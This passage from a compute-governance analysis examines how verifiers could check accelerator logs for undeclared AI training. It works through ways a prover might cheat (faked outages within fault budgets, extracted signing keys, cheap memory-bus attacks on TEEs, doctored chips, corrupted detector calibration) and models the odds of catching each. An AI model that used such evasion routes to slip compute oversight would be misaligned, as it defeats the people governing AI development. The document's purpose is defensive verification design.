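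Very few accidental crashes would fall between saving an entry and raising the counter. The table assumes 6,900 chip restarts a month at random times. A counter update takes 250 milliseconds in the first two rows and 20 milliseconds in the last.

| How often the chip makes an entry | Share of time spent updating the counter | Honest crashes during an update |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten days | 0.00003% | One in about 40 years |
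| Every hour | 0.007% | One every two months |
| Ten times a second | 20% | About 1,400 a month |

With Shavit's snapshots, even one crash during an update would justify an investigation, and several in a month would be very unlikely to happen by chance. This assumes that taking a snapshot does not make a crash more likely, which the two sides would have to test in advance. If the log recorded every kernel, crashes during updates would be routine, and an inspector could learn almost nothing from them.

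Chips also make undetected calculation errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to such errors, on a cluster of about 16,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about 20 such interruptions a month. These errors can make an honest training transcript fail to reproduce the logged weights.

### Fault budgets and the patient cheater

A hash mismatch can result from cheating, a cosmic ray or faulty checking software, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A prover who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction has less reason to fear discovery, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, false alarms will quickly destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

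The proposed answer is to learn the typical false alarms through testing and to agree on an investigation that discloses more at each step until it identifies either an error or malice. Cankaya leaves the steps open. For a gap in an accelerator's log, they might be:

1. Software compares the chip's next head, counter and restart record with the verifier's file.
2. The prover supplies power and error records for that server and its neighbors.
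3. The prover reveals the entries on both sides of the gap in an isolated facility.
4. Inspectors examine the board.

Cankaya suggests limiting the number of tolerated faults to guard against leaks. A similar limit, or fault budget, could apply to outages. Suppose the expected number of interruptions is 863 a month and the limit is 950. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 29, so an honest prover would exceed the limit in about one month in 700. But a prover that knows the limit could fake about 87 outages in an average month without exceeding it.

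The length of those outages matters more than their number. A chip reported as broken can keep doing undeclared work if the prover can erase its log entries later or never returns it to service. If each of the 87 outages covered eight chips for six hours, the prover could hide 1.5 × 10²² operations, about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-3. If each lasted the whole month, the prover could hide 1.8 × 10²⁴, about three times the amount used to train Chinchilla. The budget should therefore limit chip-hours as well as incidents.

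The verifier can also investigate a random sample of failures, even when they are within the budget. Checking 5% would mean about 48 investigations a month. Even if an investigation exposed a fake outage only half the time, a prover that faked 87 outages a month would have an 11% chance of going undetected for one month and almost no chance of going undetected for a year.

A more patient prover could fake five outages a month, each covering one server for the whole month. It would have a 22% chance of going a year without being exposed, and at full speed the 40 chips could do 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that year, about twice the total used to train Chinchilla. Investigating every outage longer than a day would make this much riskier for the prover, but inspectors might then have to examine several hundred servers a month.

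## Extracted keys, altered hardware and physical inspection

A prover that fakes outages still cannot forge its chip's signature. If it could copy the chip's private key, it would not need to fake outages, because it could produce a false log with valid signatures and no gaps on any computer. Signed heads, counters, nonces and check-ins all work only if the prover cannot copy the key or alter the counter, but the prover keeps the chip in its own building for years.

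### What an extracted key allows

Suppose the prover extracts the example chip's key at 16:30. The inspector already has the head (h₈, 8) from the 16:05 check-in, which fixes the entries from run B, so the prover can't use the key to hide them. But the prover can write anything from entry 9 onward. The chip can keep recording an accurate log, which the prover discards, while another computer signs a false one with the extracted key.

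At the next check-in, that computer signs the inspector's nonce together with the false head and whatever counter value the inspector expects. If the prover had extracted the key before the first check-in, the inspector would have no earlier head to compare with the false one, and the whole history could be false.

| Defense | Effect once the prover has the key |
|---|---|
| Hardware counter | None, because the prover can put any number in the signed message |
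| Nonce | Shows that someone with the key replied, but not that the chip did |
| Heads already in the verifier's file | Still fix every entry up to the latest one filed |
| Outside timestamps | Still prevent the prover from backdating a false head |
| Forward-secure keys | Still prevent forgery in periods whose keys the chip had already erased |
| Server acknowledgements | Still hold the chip frozen until the server acknowledges its true hash |

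The last defense in the table is the only one that still constrains new entries. If the prover sends the server a false hash, the acknowledgement won't match the hash inside the chip, and the chip won't resume. To get around this, the prover would have to alter the chip as well as extract its key.

False entries also need believable contents, since the inspector can ask for the data behind any hash. The prover could fill the gaps with weights from the declared run A. But if the chip spent six hours on run A and two on an undeclared run B, and the false log assigned all eight to run A, run A would appear to have taken a third more chip-hours than it did. A verifier that repeated part of run A could notice the excess.

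The manufacturer's root key would be much more useful to an attacker than one chip's key, because its holder could certify keys for chips that don't exist. An owner who could only lower a chip's counter would gain less, because the chain heads the verifier has on file limit any rollback.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. All three require physical access to the connection between a processor and its memory.

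Intel (2025) attributes Battering RAM to a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and WireTap to one from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Both worked against Intel SGX. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM also affected AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines, and that the equipment cost $50.

These two attacks used an older type of server memory. In October the WireTap researchers extended their work to DDR5, the current type, in an attack called TEE.fail. It affects Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the researchers extracted keys from SEV-SNP and from TDX, Intel's equivalent, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

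The researchers also defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation. They extracted keys through the host computer's memory, without opening the GPU. With these keys, they could run AI work outside any protection while the customer's checks still passed.

A signing key that never leaves the accelerator would not cross the host's memory connection, so TEE.fail does not show that an owner could extract it. But Shavit suggests that an AI chip without attestation hardware could be permanently paired with a host processor that has it, and that pair would have the host's weaknesses. Any counter service that runs in the TEEs of the prover's servers would have them too.

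Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says TEE.fail takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel. Those requirements might stop someone who has only physical access, such as a cleaner, but a prover owns the hardware and chooses the operating system.

Intel said after TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Excluding these attacks may be reasonable for products that protect cloud customers, whose provider employs guards and has a reputation to protect, but it does not help a verifier.

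### What changed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), announced in September, describes another memory attack, which makes a server read old data as if it were new. The attack uses a device that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News, and works against Intel TDX, newer versions of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP. On TDX, the researchers also forged attestation reports.

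DDRop is a replay attack on a computer's working memory. Memory encryption in these products keeps data secret, but the processor cannot check whether the data are current. Intel and AMD left out freshness checks so that they could protect larger memories, according to earlier comments by the Battering RAM researchers reported by The Hacker News (2025).

This weakens rollback defenses that keep the latest hash or counter value in working memory, as ROTE and Nimble do. De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked virtual machines rather than logging services, but a service that relied on the same memory could not assume that its stored hash was the latest. An accelerator could avoid the problem by keeping the hash and entry count inside the processor, where they would take less than 50 bytes.

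The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described a software-only attack that can forge SEV-SNP attestation reports. An inspector would find no altered hardware after such an attack.

Manufacturers have begun to take physical attacks more seriously in some products. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The product pictured is a Versal Gen 2, which is a reprogrammable chip and not a data-center GPU.

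### Inspecting a random sample

Shavit accepts that a determined owner with unlimited physical access can defeat both attestation and the rule that a chip runs only signed firmware. His design therefore has inspectors check chips for damage afterward. He argues that most hardware attacks harm the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from an inspector, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging.

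The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the log and examines the logging hardware for tampering. The inspection can take place in the data center or at a neutral site. Servers are easy to remove, and the prover can take out the storage drives before transport to protect its secrets.

The argument is stronger for attacks that open a chip than for attacks on a memory connection. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install, and someone could presumably remove it as quickly. A key the prover extracted in March would still work in July, when the inspector might find an undamaged chip in an ordinary server. Inspectors would therefore need seals on the server as well as the chip, and a record of who had opened the server.

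Inspecting every chip would be impractical, but a large training run needs many chips, and the verifier has to find only one. Shavit calculates the necessary sample as follows:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
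| H | Size of the run, in operations | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
| T | Length of the run, in days | 365 |
| C | Chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period, in days | 30 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. The run needs H/a ≈ 114,600 chip-days. Over a year, this is the work of 314 chips, or 0.314% of the fleet.
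2. A chip in constant use has a 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot in 30 days.
3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.298% chance of being in the run and having a snapshot from it.
4. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − 0.00298)ⁿ, which falls to 10% when n is about 771.

To have a 90% chance of catching the run over a year, the verifier would need to inspect 771 chips, or 64 every 30 days. The chance of catching it in any one month is only about 17%.

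Shavit counts only snapshots taken after a run has passed the permitted size, H, because a prover could legally have stopped before then. The formula therefore applies to runs of at least 2H.

The prover gains little by changing the schedule. Finishing the same work in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, and that month's 64 inspections would have a 91% chance of finding a chip with a snapshot. Spreading the work over more than a year would use fewer chips but expose them to more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of discovery by less than 5%.

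Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one run, so an international verifier would have to treat all of them as a single prover. Shavit estimates that a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require 232,000 inspections a year. If an inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 in 2021.

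### When inspectors miss a doctored chip

Shavit's figures assume that an inspector who picks the right chip will find either a genuine snapshot or signs of tampering. Suppose instead that the prover has doctored all 314 chips so their logs look innocent, and an inspector recognizes a doctored chip only with probability d.

The snapshots no longer help, so d replaces the term 1 − e^(−fTₘ). Each inspection now exposes the run with probability (H/aTC) × d, or 0.00314d. The number of inspections needed in a year is

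n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 0.00314d)

For small x, ln(1 − x) is almost exactly −x, so n ≈ 733/d.

| Chance of recognizing a doctored chip (d) | Inspections a year for a 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|
| 100% | 733 |
| 50% | 1,466 |
| 10% | 7,334 |
| 1% | About 73,000 |

At 10%, the inspectors would have to examine 20 chips a day in this fleet alone, and Shavit's worldwide inspectorate would need about 2,200 people. At 1%, they would need to do almost as many inspections as the prover has chips.

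The formula is also optimistic because it treats inspections as independent. A prover would probably alter all 314 chips in the same way, so inspectors who could not recognize the method on one chip would not recognize it on the others. If there is a 50% chance that their instruments cannot detect the method, the chance of discovery cannot exceed 50%, however many chips they examine.

Improving the examinations would help more than adding more of them. The verifier could take apart a few sampled chips, or store detailed images and examine them again when instruments improve. Ansari describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, though its designers do not consider that level feasible yet.

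### Records that the chip does not write

A prover that has copied the chip's key can forge its log, but the forged log must also agree with records that other devices made at the time. Suppose the prover drops the boot session that contains run B and claims that the chip was off from 11:30 to 13:30. If the verifier had its own meter on the chip's power supply, the readings would show heavy current for those two hours. The prover might then offer a different explanation, which could be harder to check.

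| Prover's explanation for the two hours | What the current record must show to refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The chip was off | Much more current than a switched-off chip would draw | An ordinary meter should be enough |
| The chip was idle | A pattern unlike idling | Kimpson's detector recognized training |
| The chip was serving a declared model | A pattern unlike that model's normal use | Kimpson's detector recognized training, even when disguised |
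| The chip was training run A | A pattern unlike run A | Kimpson did not test this |

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one NVIDIA H200. The detector had learned only from permitted work, which here meant idling, reading prompts and generating text. It judged the current in five-second windows and flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as running it alongside permitted work. Two hours of run B would contain 1,440 windows, so the prover would have very little chance of hiding the run from a detector that worked this well.

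Other detectors have learned from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson cites two from 2026 that were 97% and 98% accurate under ordinary conditions. Their detection rates fell to 48% and 43% against some disguises they had not learned. In one of the studies, a second test raised the rate to at least 98%.

Kimpson's recordings of permitted work were easy to corrupt. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one disguised run from the detector. The detector still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed a simple test. The verifier would have to watch the operator make the recording and later test the detector with training that closely resembles the permitted work.

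An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector also reacts to non-AI work and to training that discards every update and so produces no model.

Scale is another problem. Kimpson used a small model on a single GPU and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. One false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day across 100,000 GPUs. That estimate is very uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of declared inference, but no inspectorate could investigate nearly that many. The verifier could instead check the record only for hours when a log has a suspicious gap and for a random sample of other hours.

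Storage need not be an obstacle, because the detector uses only 25 numbers from each window of the signal. These take up less than two megabytes per GPU per day, compared with about 35 gigabytes for the raw signal.

An electricity meter for the whole data center would be easier to install but much less informative. In Shavit's example, the undeclared run uses 0.3% of the chips, so it would use roughly 0.3% of the chips' total electricity, a share that ordinary changes in workload could hide.

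Network taps could also expose the missing session. If the verifier's copy of the hash stream continued from 11:30 to 13:30, the prover would have to produce the traffic that was hashed. But most training traffic stays inside a group of servers, where Cankaya's taps normally don't reach, so a run on data already there might leave few traces outside. Cankaya would therefore put a boundary around the whole training cluster or tap its much faster internal links. Researchers still have to establish whether tapping those links is practical.

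Neither kind of record avoids the original problem. A meter's record is also a log, and a prover holding the only copy could delete parts of it. Kimpson assumes that the verifier owns the probe and the operator can't touch it, but in a prover's data center, someone would have to guard the probe.

### Whether to trust the chip at all

Specialists who accept that owners can attack their own chips disagree about how to respond. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof. It has to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other non-state groups, and produce evidence of cheating by states, as nuclear inspections do. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing.

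The argument about cost is weaker for runs near 10²⁵ operations, which need hundreds of chips rather than thousands. It also depends on each chip requiring laborious work, while the memory-bus attacks were quick and cheap. Nobody has shown a comparable attack on the key inside an accelerator, so the cost per chip is unknown.

Petrie and Aarne also accept tamper evidence for checking past conduct, but rely on a secure enclosure to provide it. The enclosure would address the memory-bus attacks if it surrounded the memory as well as the processor. In one version, the device derives its key from the electrical properties of the enclosure wall, so breaking through the wall destroys the key.

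An enclosure could be as small as a chip or as large as a data center. Larger enclosures would be quicker to design, but they would need spare accelerators inside because operators could not open them to replace a failed part without raising suspicion. Petrie and Aarne found four commercial devices with the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

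Cankaya would not rely on a complex chip made outside the verifier's own country, even after an inspection. He cites research in which a malicious change during manufacturing added no parts and was nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. He regards seals and keys derived from enclosures as useful extra layers. In his design, both sides inspect simple optical parts, each side checks the results on its own processors, and cameras or guards record who enters the data center and what they touch. This requires more intrusion into the data center, which a prover may dislike as much as a foreign chip.

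Whether a verifier can follow Ansari depends largely on who made the accelerator. A domestic regulator checking a company that buys its chips can reasonably do so, because the company had no part in making them and would have to tamper with them one at a time. If the prover is the US government and the chips come from an American manufacturer, a foreign verifier has to consider that the two might cooperate. Shavit raises this possibility for the firmware, which the manufacturer could write with a hidden way to turn off logging. Every chip in the random sample would then look the same, and none would show signs of tampering.

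Cankaya's caution therefore seems justified for agreements between rivals, at least until someone finds a way to prove that a chip has no backdoor. The accelerator's log could still serve as the prover's own account of its work, which the verifier would check against the taps and meters.
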